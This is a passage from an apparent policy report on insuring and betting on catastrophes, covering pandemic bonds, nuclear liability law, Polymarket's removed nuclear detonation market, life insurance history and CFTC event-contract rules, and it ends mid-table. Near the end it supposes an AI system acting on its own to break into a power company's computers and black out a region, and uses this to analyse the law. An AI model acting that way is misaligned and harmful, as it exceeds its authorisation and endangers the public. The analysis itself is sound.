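Public bodies have mostly gone back to holding the money themselves. The World Bank replaced its facility with a smaller, donor-supported fund, according to Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*. The Bank also hosts the Pandemic Fund, which pays for preparedness. The Pandemic Fund (2025) has since set rules for emergency financing, which it intends to send through projects and agencies already at work in the affected countries. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, set up a $500 million fund in 2024 that a committee can release after the WHO declares an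 emergency. No investor earns interest while a committee decides, but Madhav and colleagues warn that such discretion makes it harder for countries to know what they will get.

Outbreak insurance still exists. African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, has sold Senegal a policy that pays after a set number of laboratory-confirmed cases of Ebola or a related virus, without requiring deaths in a second country. The policy is close to what the World Bank's critics had asked for, but it covers one country and two kinds of disease, and has attracted very little attention.

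Betting on disease has become much easier. As measles spread through Texas and other states in 2025, the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket offered contracts on how many cases the United States would record that year. Unlike in the Iowa market, anyone with an account could bet on more children falling ill. Congress's 2010 law on event contracts names war, terrorism and assassination but not disease. No official seems to have had to defend the measles contracts, perhaps because measles kills few Americans or because critics were focused mostly on bets on war.

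| Case | Outcome | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank pandemic bonds | Launched and then ended | Slow, costly cover, made worse by anger at investors' returns |
| Swiss Re's mortality bonds | Never seriously attacked | They offset a real loss, and few people knew of them |
| Iowa influenza market | Launched and then ended | Unclear, but with no known backlash |
| Pandemic Risk Insurance Act | Closest to withdrawn before launch, though it died in Congress | Losses too large for insurers, and weak demand |
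| Senegal's outbreak policy | Never seriously attacked | Simple trigger and little publicity |
| Measles contracts | Never seriously attacked so far | Unclear |

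## Nuclear liability law and the bet on a nuclear detonation

Since 1957, American law has limited what the nuclear industry would have to pay after a reactor accident. Opponents have fought that limit in Congress, at the ballot box and in the Supreme Court, but Congress has extended the law to 2065. In March 2026, by contrast, the betting exchange Polymarket gave in to opposition and removed a market on a nuclear explosion within about a day of advertising it.

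### How reactor owners share the cost of an accident

In March 1957, a government study estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and power companies didn't want to build without more protection. That September, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. It limited liability for one accident to $560 million, or 8% of the study's estimate of property damage, and the government promised to pay $500 million of that. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) write in *The Price-Anderson Act* that the law was meant to make sure victims could get some money and to remove a barrier to private investment.

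Congress later moved most of the cost to reactor owners. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains the current rules. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owner of every large reactor pays an equal share of the excess, up to $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the insurance and these payments total up to about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Reactor owners bear all the liability, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. Trout's proposal for AI developers copies these features.

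Suppose an accident at one reactor does $90 billion of damage, roughly what the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan had cost the public by the time of the Congressional Research Service's report.

| Who pays | Amount | Share of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The site's private insurer | $0.5 billion | 0.6% |
| The owners of all 95 reactors | $15.8 billion | 17.5% |
| Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | $73.7 billion | 81.9% |

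The owners' money would also arrive slowly. They would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, or about $2.3 billion together, so collecting it all would take nearly seven years. Unless somebody lent money against those payments, victims would receive about $2.8 billion in the first year, or 3% of their losses. The limit on total liability would be higher if several reactors failed, and the Congressional Research Service puts it at $47.8 billion for an accident like Fukushima, with releases from three reactors.

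The private layer is cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average premium for a site with one reactor as about $1.1 million in 2025. That is 0.22% of the cover, so premiums would pay for one total loss in about 450 years of operation, before expenses. The larger layer gives owners a weaker reason to be careful, because they all pay the same charge per reactor regardless of how careful they are.

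Sharing the bill gives reactor owners a reason to watch one another. In 1979, American power companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, and it still does. But the shared charge was then only $5 million per reactor, so the companies probably feared it less than the chance that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power.

### The neighbours' lawsuit

In the 1970s, Duke Power was building two nuclear plants in North and South Carolina. Forty nearby residents joined an environmental group and a labour organisation in a lawsuit to overturn the Price-Anderson Act. A federal judge ruled for them in 1977, finding that the Act's $560 million limit on liability bore no rational relation to the damage an accident could do, that it encouraged carelessness, and that it made victims bear the losses for a benefit the whole country shared.

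The Supreme Court reversed his decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress could reasonably limit liability to encourage private companies to build reactors. He thought the law gave victims a fair substitute for an ordinary lawsuit, since they would not have to prove fault after a serious accident and Congress had promised to act if the damage exceeded the limit. He also doubted that the limit would make operators careless, because the government would still license their plants and an accident might bankrupt them anyway.

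Nine months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC says insurers had $140 million available for the public by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. Adjusters advanced living expenses to these families and asked them to return whatever they didn't spend, and the families sent back several thousand dollars. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last case ended in 2003, claims and legal costs had come to about $71 million, roughly half the available cover, so the owners of other reactors paid nothing.

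The plant's owner lost far more than the public claimed in compensation. ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents* reports that insurers paid the operator $300 million for its property, but the cleanup cost about $1 billion, and the owner came close to bankruptcy. Burger was right that an accident would be ruinous for a power company even if its liability to others was capped. This strong incentive to avoid an accident did not prevent one, and the NRC responded with a rule that now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for on-site damage.

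The accident was a good test of how quickly insurers could pay small claims, but it did not test the limit because the damage never came close to it. No American reactor accident since has come close either.

### What the limit is worth to the industry

The longest-running complaint about the Price-Anderson Act is that it is a hidden subsidy. If reactor owners had to insure against the worst possible accident, their premiums would be higher. In the $90 billion example, the industry avoids paying for $73.7 billion of damage. That protection is worth about $740,000 a year to each reactor if the annual chance of such an accident is one in 100,000 per reactor, and about $7.4 million if the chance is one in 10,000.

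Published estimates of the subsidy that reactor owners receive from the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap vary widely. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor each year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated only $600,000, which was less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. For 95 reactors, the total would range from $57 million to $2.1 billion a year, before adjusting for inflation. Owners would keep some of this saving without the Act, because bankruptcy also limits what they can lose.

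The subsidy has critics on both left and right. Environment America's *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy* warns that taxpayers would have to cover the damage above the limit. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Firey (2026) objects in *Trump Sweetens the Nuclear Energy Pot, But Will Anyone Play?* to a long history of government money and "other breaks" for nuclear power.

But taxpayers might refuse to pay, and then the victims would bear the loss. They could not have protected themselves, because American home insurance excludes nuclear accidents. If the victims of the $90 billion accident shared $16.3 billion in proportion to their losses, a family that lost a $400,000 house would receive about $72,000. Victims of an accident at a reactor below 100 megawatts might do worse, because the liability limit for those reactors is still the $560 million that Congress chose in 1957, although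 prices have risen more than elevenfold since then.

Owners could also fail to pay their share. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined the insurance rules for plants owned by limited liability companies. A parent that owns a reactor through such a company risks only what it has invested, so the reactor's owner may be judgment-proof even when its parent is rich.

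Supporters reply that without the limit there would be no industry to pay anyone. The Congressional Research Service calls the limits "crucial" to the industry's beginnings in the 1950s and says that power companies still won't build reactors without them. A dispute in 2026 suggests that investors care about liability. According to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which reproduces a *Financial Times* report, Japan had agreed to help finance small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, but the talks ran into trouble because Japanese lenders feared they might be liable for a meltdown. American officials promised that they wouldn't be, but hadn't put the promise into legal terms.

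Critics can fairly ask why private insurers won't offer more cover for reactors that the industry calls safe. Private cover has grown from $60 million in 1957 to $500 million, but the 1957 figure would be worth about $690 million today. Insurers therefore offer less in real terms than they did at the start, although no accident has ever exhausted the private layer. They may worry less about the average loss than about the chance of one enormous claim, which they can't estimate. If so, their reluctance doesn't prove that reactors are dangerous, but someone else still has to bear the risk they decline.

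### Why Congress kept renewing it

In June 1976, Californians voted on Proposition 15, which would have stopped new nuclear plants and forced existing ones to reduce their output unless the industry accepted full liability and met several safety conditions. Voters rejected it by about two to one. Because the measure combined liability with the future of nuclear power, we can't infer from the result how many people supported the liability limit itself.

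The most recent renewal attracted much less attention. Congress put a 40-year extension, to 2065, into a package of spending bills that President Biden signed on 23 March 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* described the provision as "tucked away" in the legislation. Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power, complained in *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* that Congress had held no hearing on it. The long extension also spared the industry the regular renewals that had let opponents raise the issue.

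The Price-Anderson Act belongs in the "attacked and kept" row of the scale, which none of the terrorism or pandemic schemes reached. Its critics made a moral argument about fairness, forced the government to answer it in the Supreme Court, and lost. Like the traders at Borough Market after the London Bridge attack, they wanted more insurance, in this case bought by the industry, so they were not objecting to insurance itself. The neighbours who sued Duke Power also expected to be among the victims, so their objection was not repugnance in Roth's sense.

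The law Congress passed in 1957 almost openly set a sum of money against thousands of deaths, but hardly anyone seems to have objected to that. If people reacted strongly to every taboo trade-off, this one should have caused outrage. Perhaps few people objected because the money was for victims, or because few read the law alongside the study that had estimated 3,400 deaths. The record is therefore good evidence that an insurance scheme can survive anger about who pays, but weak evidence about what would happen if people found the scheme itself disgusting.

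### Japan's unlimited liability

Many critics of the American limit prefer the rule Japan adopted in a 1961 law, which makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable for all the damage from an accident, whether or not it was careless. The law also required operators to arrange financial cover in advance. By 2011 the required amount was ¥120 billion per site, or about $1.5 billion at the time, but the Fukushima disaster cost about 60 times as much.

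The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could not pay that from its own funds. The government created a public body to lend TEPCO the money, and in 2012 spent ¥1 trillion to take control of the company. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators are repaying the loans over decades, partly through their customers' electricity bills. The public and the rest of the industry therefore shared the cost, much as they would have under a law like Price-Anderson, but the government had to work out the arrangement after the accident.

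Unlimited liability still helped the victims by giving them a legal claim to all of their losses, while Americans with losses above the limit would depend on Congress to vote for compensation. It is harder to argue that unlimited liability made TEPCO careful. In 2008, the company's own calculations showed that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the plant, and its managers put off building stronger defences. TEPCO was judgment-proof against a disaster of this size, though one company's failure can't show that liability never works.

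Holding managers personally liable did not solve the problem either. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion over the Fukushima disaster, more than any individual could pay. A higher court overturned the order in 2025.

### The bet on a nuclear detonation

In November 2025 Polymarket, an exchange where people use cryptocurrency to trade event contracts, listed a market called "Nuclear weapon detonation by…?". It eventually had closing dates of 31 March, 30 June and 31 December 2026. According to the contract wording preserved by Struct, a website that tracks Polymarket's trades, "yes" would win if anyone set off a nuclear weapon anywhere on Earth or in space, even in a test or by accident. A conventional bomb that scattered radioactive material would not count.

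The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on Saturday 28 February 2026. The day before, traders had bet about $10,000 on a nuclear detonation. By the following Tuesday, they were betting almost $244,000 in a day, according to Futurism's *Polymarket Quietly Takes Down Bet On Nuclear Detonation*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. That day, Polymarket announced on X that its traders saw a 22% chance of a detonation in 2026.

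The journalist David Sirota wrote on X that Polymarket "would monetize a nuclear attack" at a time when government insiders might be placing bets. His post drew more than 4.6 million views, according to The Daily Dot's *Polymarket quietly pulls nuclear detonation prediction market* (2026). Polymarket deleted its own post and took down the market. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reported the removal before 5 a.m. on Wednesday, New York time.

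Reports differ on how much people had bet. The Block reported at least $650,000, based on a saved copy of the page, while Futurism gives more than $830,000 and The Daily Dot more than $847,000. These figures probably come from different times on a busy day. Struct's totals for the three contracts add up to about $1.2 million, perhaps because Struct counts trades differently. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* says the market was up for only "a few hours", but it had been open for about four months.

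It also wasn't the first of its kind. CoinDesk's *Polymarket shelves nuclear detonation markets after outcry* mentions versions for 2023 and 2025, but there were others, the largest in 2024. Orrery's *Nuclear weapon detonation in 2025?* gives a much higher total for the full-year 2025 market than CoinDesk does.

| Period of the bet | Amount traded | Traders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nearly $700,000 | Not reported | CoinDesk |
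| July to December 2024 | $5 million | 6,368 | Struct |
| December 2024 to June 2025 | $1 million | 2,631 | Struct |
| July to September 2025 | $287,000 | 666 | Struct |
| All of 2025 | $1.7 million or $2.9 million | Not reported | CoinDesk; Orrery |
| To March 2026 (removed) | $761,000 | 1,014 | Struct |
| To June 2026 (removed) | $328,000 | 626 | Struct |
| To December 2026 (removed) | $139,000 | 365 | Struct |

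### Whether the critics were right

Sirota's objection was that officials could make money from a nuclear attack. An official who had bought $10,000 of "yes" contracts for 2026 at 22 cents would have made a profit of about $35,000 from a detonation, which is too little to tempt anyone with the power to start a nuclear war. After a large war, the official might not even have been able to collect. A planned weapons test is a more realistic danger, because an official who knew about it could have made the same profit without hurting anyone except the traders on the other side. The objection was therefore much stronger as a complaint about insider trading than about sabotage.

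Polymarket defended its markets on the Middle East by saying that people caught up in the attacks had urgent questions and could get better answers from prices than from television news. The nuclear market fit this defense poorly. Its 22% probability covered war, tests and accidents together, so a family in Tehran could not have learned from it how likely an attack was. The price also rested on very little money. Dustin Gouker, a prediction market analyst, told the news site Decrypt that a thinly traded market can send false signals, and that whatever people might learn from this one didn't justify letting them speculate on it.

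If Polymarket had counted only attacks, its forecast would have been more useful, but the bet would have been more offensive, because "yes" would have paid out only if someone used a nuclear weapon against other people.

### Why this version and not the earlier ones

The war clearly contributed to the removal, but it doesn't fully explain it. The war made a nuclear attack seem possible, and people were already suspicious of Polymarket because new accounts had won about $1 million by betting on the American strikes shortly before they happened. But when Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025 and American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, two versions of the nuclear bet were open, and both stayed open until their closing dates. High odds don't explain the removal either, since CoinDesk reports that the price of the 2023 version once implied a 19% chance.

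Polymarket had also become much better known. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that its number of daily users had tripled in a year, to more than 150,000. Yet fewer people traded the 2026 nuclear contracts than the 2024 version. Most of the people who objected were not customers, and Sirota's post had more than 2,000 times as many views as the contracts had traders.

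The most likely remaining explanation for the outcry is Polymarket's own announcement, together with the war. The market had been open for months, but the outcry came on the day Polymarket advertised it, three days after the bombing began. Some users might have found the bet anyway, since trading was rising fast, but the announcement gave critics a number to cite, a company to blame and a reason to write about it that day. The same announcement in a quiet week might have drawn little notice.

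Polymarket also had little reason to defend this market. Struct lists no fees from any of the three contracts. A separate market on when the United States would next strike Iran attracted $56.4 million, about 67 times as much as the nuclear one, and The Daily Dot found it still open after the nuclear market was gone. In June 2026, Struct also still listed a market on whether Russia would test a nuclear weapon, with $4.58 million of trades. If the company had wanted to stop people profiting from war, it would have closed the market on air strikes first. Instead, it closed the one that was easiest to condemn and would lose it the least money. In April it also dropped a market on American pilots shot down over Iran and apologised for it, according to *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran* (Rogelberg, 2026).

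The 2026 market counts as "launched and then ended". The cause is unusually clear because trading was growing when the company closed the market, so it didn't fail for lack of customers. The earlier versions count as "never seriously attacked", although they offered almost the same bet. Most people had probably never heard of this kind of betting at the end of 2025, so an observer then could have mistaken the lack of serious opposition for public acceptance.

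## Whether disgust fades with time, from life insurance to bets on war

People sometimes come to accept markets that once disgusted them. In the 1760s, Londoners could insure the life of a politician they had never met and collect if he died. A century later, American clergymen were telling fathers they had a duty to insure their own lives. If bets on disaster follow the same path, a market in AI risk that causes outrage in 2026 might be ordinary by 2050.

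### Insuring the lives of strangers

For most of the eighteenth century, English law let anyone insure anyone's life. Underwriters insured the lives of public figures such as Prime Minister Robert Walpole, and in 1743 they quoted odds on whether King George II would return alive from fighting in Germany. The bets on German refugees that Sandel describes were part of this trade. In 1745 Parliament banned the similar practice of insuring British ships in which the buyer had no stake, partly because such policies gave buyers a reason to have the ships sunk.

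The Life Assurance Act 1774 extended this rule to people. According to its preamble, insurance without an interest had led to "a mischievous kind of gaming". The Act makes a policy void unless the holder has an interest in the life insured, requires the policy to name whoever will benefit, and limits the payout to the value of the interest. It also covers insurance on "any other event", so Parliament was restricting an early form of event contract too.

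Judges then had to decide when the interest must exist. The coachmakers Godsall and Company had insured the life of Prime Minister William Pitt, who owed them money, for £500. Pitt died in debt in 1806, but Parliament paid his creditors. A court ruled the next year that the coachmakers could not also collect on the policy, because they had lost nothing. In 1854, in *Dalby v India and London Life*, another court rejected that reasoning and held that the holder needs an interest when buying the policy but not when the insured person dies. Somebody with an interest could therefore buy a policy and later sell it to a stranger.

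The Act did not end disapproval of life insurance, but it gave honest companies a way to distinguish themselves from bookmakers. France had banned all life insurance in 1681, and French companies did not build a lasting business until the nineteenth century.

### From blood money to a father's duty

In *Morals and Markets* (1979), the sociologist Viviana Zelizer examines why life insurance at first sold so badly in the United States. She points out that Americans already insured ships and buildings, and that sound companies offered life policies early in the nineteenth century. Yet less than $5 million of life insurance was in force in 1840. The total rose to nearly $100 million by 1850 and more than $2 billion by 1870, while the population only a little more than doubled from 1840 to 1870.

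Zelizer's explanation is that many Americans thought it sacrilegious to turn a death into cash. Some ministers condemned insurance as a lack of trust in God. Some wives wouldn't let their husbands buy a policy, because the payout would feel like the price of a husband's life, or because they feared that insuring him would kill him. Lelieveld and colleagues suggested that a milder version of this fear makes people reluctant to bet on a misfortune.

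Insurers answered in religious terms, describing a policy as a gift from a father who would go on providing for his family after his death. By the middle of the century many ministers agreed. In 1870 the preacher Henry Ward Beecher declared that the question had changed from whether a Christian might buy insurance to "can a Christian man justify himself in neglecting such a duty?" Zelizer argues that a policy had become part of dying well, like a will or a decent funeral.

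The policy itself had hardly changed, which makes this some of the best historical evidence for Tetlock's view that people will accept a taboo trade-off if it is described differently. But insurers reprinted sermons like Beecher's in their advertising, so the sermons are better evidence of what companies wanted customers to think than of what customers thought. The historian Sharon Ann Murphy, in *Investing in Life* (2010), gives more weight to families' need for insurance. Families in the growing cities lived on one man's salary and had no farm to fall back on. In 1840, New York let a wife insure her husband's life and protect the payout from his creditors, and from 1843 new mutual companies sent out agents to find customers.

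Percentage growth was fastest in the decade after the New York law, which favours Murphy's account. But the two explanations are compatible. People in need had a reason to reconsider their objection, and the ministers gave them a respectable way to drop it.

Some life insurance policies were indecent even though the buyer had an insurable interest. In the 1840s and 1850s, American companies insured slaveholders against the deaths of enslaved people, because the law treated those deaths as a loss of property.

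Life insurers also survived a serious backlash over children. From 1875, the company that became Prudential sold policies on the lives of working-class children for a few cents a week. Reformers warned that parents would neglect or even murder their children for the money, and promoted bills in many states to ban the policies. Insurers replied that the payouts were small and paid for funerals, and nearly all the bills failed. A low payout reduced the temptation to kill, much as a $100 limit would on a prediction market. But a small sum could still meet a grieving family's needs, while a trader who wants to be paid for research would need more.

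### Strangers buy in again

In 1911, the US Supreme Court considered whether someone who had bought a life insurance policy honestly could sell it to a stranger. John Burchard had needed money for an operation, so he sold his policy to a doctor named A. H. Grigsby for $100. When Burchard died, both Grigsby and Burchard's estate claimed the payout. Justice Holmes warned of a "sinister counter interest" in this case, but he ruled for Grigsby. He reasoned that people should be able to sell a policy like other property, as long as it was reasonably safe, and that Burchard had chosen the buyer himself.

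In the early 2000s, investors went further and arranged for people to buy policies they would not otherwise have wanted. An investor might lend a 75-year-old the premiums on a $5 million policy, wait two years until the insurer could no longer easily challenge it, and then take it over. Dozens of states passed laws against these deals. Life insurers lobbied for the laws partly to protect their business, because they set premiums assuming that many customers will stop paying, which investors rarely do.

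American courts disagreed about how strictly to limit investors' bets on strangers' lives. In 2010 New York's highest court held that, under the law then in force, a man could insure his own life intending to sell the policy immediately. A year later, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that a policy is void if an investor was the real buyer from the start. American judges were still stopping strangers from betting on lives 237 years after Parliament first did so.

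### The list Congress wrote in 2010

In February 2004, less than seven months after the Pentagon abandoned its prediction market, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives, licensed an exchange for event contracts called HedgeStreet (CFTC, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, 2026). HedgeStreet offered contracts on economic figures and caused no outcry.

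In the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform of 2010, Congress let the CFTC block an event contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or an activity that is illegal under federal or state law. The CFTC can add similar activities by rule. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who chaired the committee responsible, conceded that terrorism and war are real commercial risks for many businesses. She still thought a contract that hedged them would be wrong, because it would also let people bet on threats to national security. At the time, Congress was paying to keep terrorism insurance available to the same businesses.

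The same law banned contracts on box-office takings outright, but left contracts on war and terrorism to the regulator's judgement. The CFTC had just approved the box-office contracts, and the film studios lobbied against them. The strictest ban therefore applied to the subject that worried a powerful industry rather than the one most people would find most offensive.

A 2011 CFTC rule banned all five categories. According to the law firm Cahill, the rule did not define the categories or specifically require the statute's public-interest test, and nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute. The CFTC blocked one exchange's election contracts in 2012. In 2021 another exchange withdrew its contracts on American football a day before the CFTC's deadline for a decision.

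A dispute between the CFTC and Kalshi, an exchange that wanted to offer contracts on which party would control each house of Congress, changed the market. The CFTC refused to allow the contracts in September 2023, saying that betting on an election was gaming and was illegal in many states. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb ruled in its favour. She held that "gaming" means playing games, and that an election is not a game. She reasoned that if the word covered every bet, the CFTC could review every event contract, and Congress would not have needed to list particular subjects.

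Judge Cobb did not decide whether election contracts were good for the public, and her ruling left the CFTC free to act against bets on war. But exchanges expanded rapidly after the CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025. According to the CFTC, one of the largest offered about 1,600 contracts a day in April 2025 and 162,000 a year later.

### Bets on Venezuela and Iran

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. That April, the CFTC charged an American service member with using confidential information about the operation to bet on it. The bets reportedly made more than $400,000. If the charge is true, they could have done harm even if nobody killed anyone to win them, because a sudden jump in the price might have warned Maduro that the soldiers were coming. People who object for that reason are worried about the safety of the troops, which is not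 repugnance in Roth's sense.

The next controversy arose when the bombing that began on 28 February killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Kalshi and Polymarket had both offered contracts on whether he would lose power. A Polymarket contract on Iran's leader attracted more than $14 million, according to LeoDex's *CFTC Bans Prediction Markets on Political Leader Removal via War or Assassination*, although the ban in that headline was only a proposal.

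Kalshi had tried to keep its customers from profiting from a killing. If Khamenei died in office, its contracts would settle at the last price before his death. If that price was 40 cents, a trader who had paid 30 cents would receive 40 cents instead of $1. Many customers who had bet on his removal were furious. Traders could also still profit from a killing, because the price could rise before he died as they came to expect an attack.

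Other bets that spring were on the fighting itself. Polymarket's contract on two downed American airmen, which it removed in April, let traders bet on when the United States would confirm their rescue. Congressman Seth Moulton had called it disgusting. Some traders wanted a quick rescue, but those on the other side stood to gain for every day the men stayed missing. Bets on air strikes, which could kill far more people, stayed open. Critics of the rescue contract had two identifiable people to defend, while the possible victims of air strikes were harder to picture.

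Members of Congress proposed stronger laws. Senator Adam Schiff's DEATH BETS Act would ban contracts on war, terrorism, assassination and individual deaths from regulated exchanges. The BETS OFF Act, from Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Greg Casar, would also cover government actions whose outcome somebody already knows or controls. Eight senators wrote to the CFTC in April that it could use its existing powers to ban contracts on war, terrorism, elections and sports.

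In August, senators wrote a letter about contracts on natural disasters. The main arguments against war bets do not apply to most of these contracts, since nobody can cause a hurricane and few officials have secret information about one. Wildfires are an exception because a bettor could start one. Opposition to hurricane contracts is therefore closer to pure repugnance than opposition to war bets is. This matters for AI because an AI accident is more like a hurricane than an assassination.

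### The regulator's reasons

The CFTC proposed a new rule on 10 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). Under the proposal, a contract "involves" terrorism, assassination or war only if an event that is part of that activity determines who gets paid. A contract on whether Iran starts a conflict in the Strait of Hormuz would involve war, but one on how much oil passes through the strait would not, even though a war would reduce the traffic.

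The CFTC then explains why it would probably block contracts that do involve these activities. Its reasons can be sorted by the test of whether a critic would still object if a designer repaired the fault:

| The CFTC's reason | Could a designer repair it? |
|---|---|
| People planning an attack could bet against it to hide their plans | Partly, by limiting each trader's stake |
| Officials could leak secrets or trade on them | Partly, by checking identities and barring officials |
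| Nobody can be sure what has happened during a war | Often, by waiting longer to settle the contract |
| Somebody might commit violence to win the bet | Partly, by limiting each trader's stake |
| Experts who discover a plot should warn the authorities, not trade | Hardly, since paying for such knowledge is the purpose of the market |
| It is wrong "to profit from the potential assassination of a human being" | No |

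The first is the trick Bailey overlooked in 2003, in which terrorists push down the price on their real target. The last is a moral judgement that does not depend on anyone's conduct changing. Such a judgement is unusual in a financial regulation, and it comes close to Sandel's objection to gaining from other people's deaths.

The CFTC also says that these contracts have "very little informational value", because people who know about a planned attack cannot legally trade. Yet it cites the Maduro case, in which somebody with that knowledge allegedly did trade. The price of a contract on a secret operation may therefore be uninformative unless somebody trades illegally, in which case it may be dangerous. This is a good argument against contracts on particular raids, but a weaker one against contracts on slower developments, such as unrest in a country, which outsiders can study without secret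 information.

The June proposal would treat a vaguely worded contract as involving terrorism, war or assassination if that activity could trigger a payout. A contract on whether Maduro leaves office would count, because an assassin could remove him. An exchange could avoid this by listing the acceptable causes, such as losing an election, resigning or dying naturally. Under the proposal, the bets on Khamenei's removal would have needed narrower wording than Kalshi's.

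### The final rule

Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that the CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) describes a rule very similar to the June proposal, with the same timetable and the same test for whether a contract involves a listed activity. The CFTC must start a review within ten days of a contract's listing and explain its concerns to the exchange by day 15. It may issue an order by day 90, and if it doesn't, the contract can stay.

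The clearest change is in how firmly the CFTC states what it expects to decide. In June it called contracts on terrorism, assassination and war "highly likely" to be against the public interest. It now expects to reach that conclusion in the overwhelming majority of cases where a contract settles directly on one of these activities. Neither EconoTimes nor *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) mentions how the CFTC treats vaguely worded contracts, which could decide whether some bets on AI are allowed.

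No subject is banned automatically. Gayed contrasts this with the CFTC's May 2024 proposal to prohibit all five categories, which the agency withdrew in February 2026 under a new chairman, Michael Selig. The CFTC argued in June that the statute allows it to judge only contracts that an exchange has submitted. In *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, Reed Shaw (2026) accuses the agency of misapplying the law and burdening itself with needless procedure.

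Shaw's complaint matters in practice because war bets are often short. A contract on whether bombing will start this month could open, attract millions of dollars and pay the winners well before day 90. The CFTC can ask an exchange to stop trading during a review, but said in June that no law requires the exchange to agree. If the CFTC blocks a contract that is still open, it expects the exchange to refund what traders paid, so someone who bought at 5 cents would get back only 5 cents even if the price had risen to 60 cents.

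The rule also applies only to exchanges registered with the CFTC, and the alleged bets on Maduro's capture took place on an unregistered one. In June the CFTC counted the risk of driving traders abroad as a reason against blocking a contract. Public pressure may remain the only effective restraint on an offshore exchange, as it was for the nuclear detonation market.

According to Gayed, the CFTC proposed limits on how exchanges advertise, including on promotions by paid influencers, a day before it approved the rule. If backlashes start with publicity, less advertising could mean fewer of them, even if the exchanges keep offering the same bets.

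### Three contracts on AI

Suppose that a registered exchange offers three contracts, each of which pays $1 if the event happens before the end of 2027:

- **Attack:** terrorists use an AI system to carry out an attack that kills at least 100 people.
- **Accident:** an accident involving an AI system causes more than $10 billion of damage.
- **Report:** a named developer reports a serious safety incident to a government agency.

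The rule clearly applies to the attack contract, because the attack determines who gets paid. The use of AI makes no difference. The CFTC interprets terrorism to include cyberattacks, and gives the example of a politically motivated attack that shuts down New York's electricity transmission for more than 24 hours. An attack inside the United States would also be illegal, which is enough on its own to bring the contract under the rule. The CFTC would almost certainly block it.

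Traders could still bet on the consequences of an attack. The CFTC says a contract on new airport screening does not involve terrorism, because a government agency lawfully decides on the screening. By the same reasoning, an exchange could offer a contract on whether the government will order a developer to withdraw its model. Terrorists who planned to use that model could buy the contract before attacking. They would have much the same motive as someone holding the banned contract, though they could not be sure the government would react.

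The accident contract seems to fall outside the rule, since an accident is not terrorism, assassination or war. But if the contract said only that an AI system "causes" $10 billion of damage, a terrorist or an army could cause that damage, and the June proposal would treat the contract as involving terrorism or war. The exchange could solve this by excluding deliberate attacks. The exclusion would also discourage sabotage, because a saboteur who was found out would lose the bet, just as an owner who burns down an insured building loses the claim. It would not stop an engineer who notices a flaw from buying "yes" contracts and keeping quiet.

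An exchange might instead base a contract on a published index of insurers' losses from AI. This would resemble the CFTC's example of a contract on oil traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which the CFTC says does not involve war because traffic is a measurement. But the CFTC also says that a contract on whether Iran's uranium plants remain functional does involve war, since bombs could destroy them. War could also disrupt oil traffic, and the CFTC does not clearly distinguish a measurement from an act of war, so a contract on a loss index could be treated either way.

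An AI system that acts on its own raises a harder problem. Suppose it breaks into a power company's computers without being told to and blacks out a region. A person who did this would be committing a crime, but it is unclear whether the same conduct counts as an "activity that is unlawful" when no person intended it. If it does, the CFTC could review a contract on the kind of accident that worries AI safety researchers most.

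The contract on safety incident reports is the least likely to fall under the rule on illegal activity. The CFTC treats a contract on whether someone will commit murder as involving illegal activity, but not a contract on whether a court will convict a fraudster, because convicting someone is lawful. Reporting a safety incident is also lawful, even if the incident involved a crime.

This contract could still do damage. If "no" costs 80 cents, a manager could buy 100,000 "no" contracts for $80,000 and make $20,000 by delaying the report until 2028. The CFTC worries about the same problem in sport, where it expects to block contracts on a particular player's injury or a referee's decision. It can review those because sport counts as gaming. For the report contract, it would have to rely on its general rules against fraud and easily manipulated contracts.

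| Contract | Does the rule apply? | Likely result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
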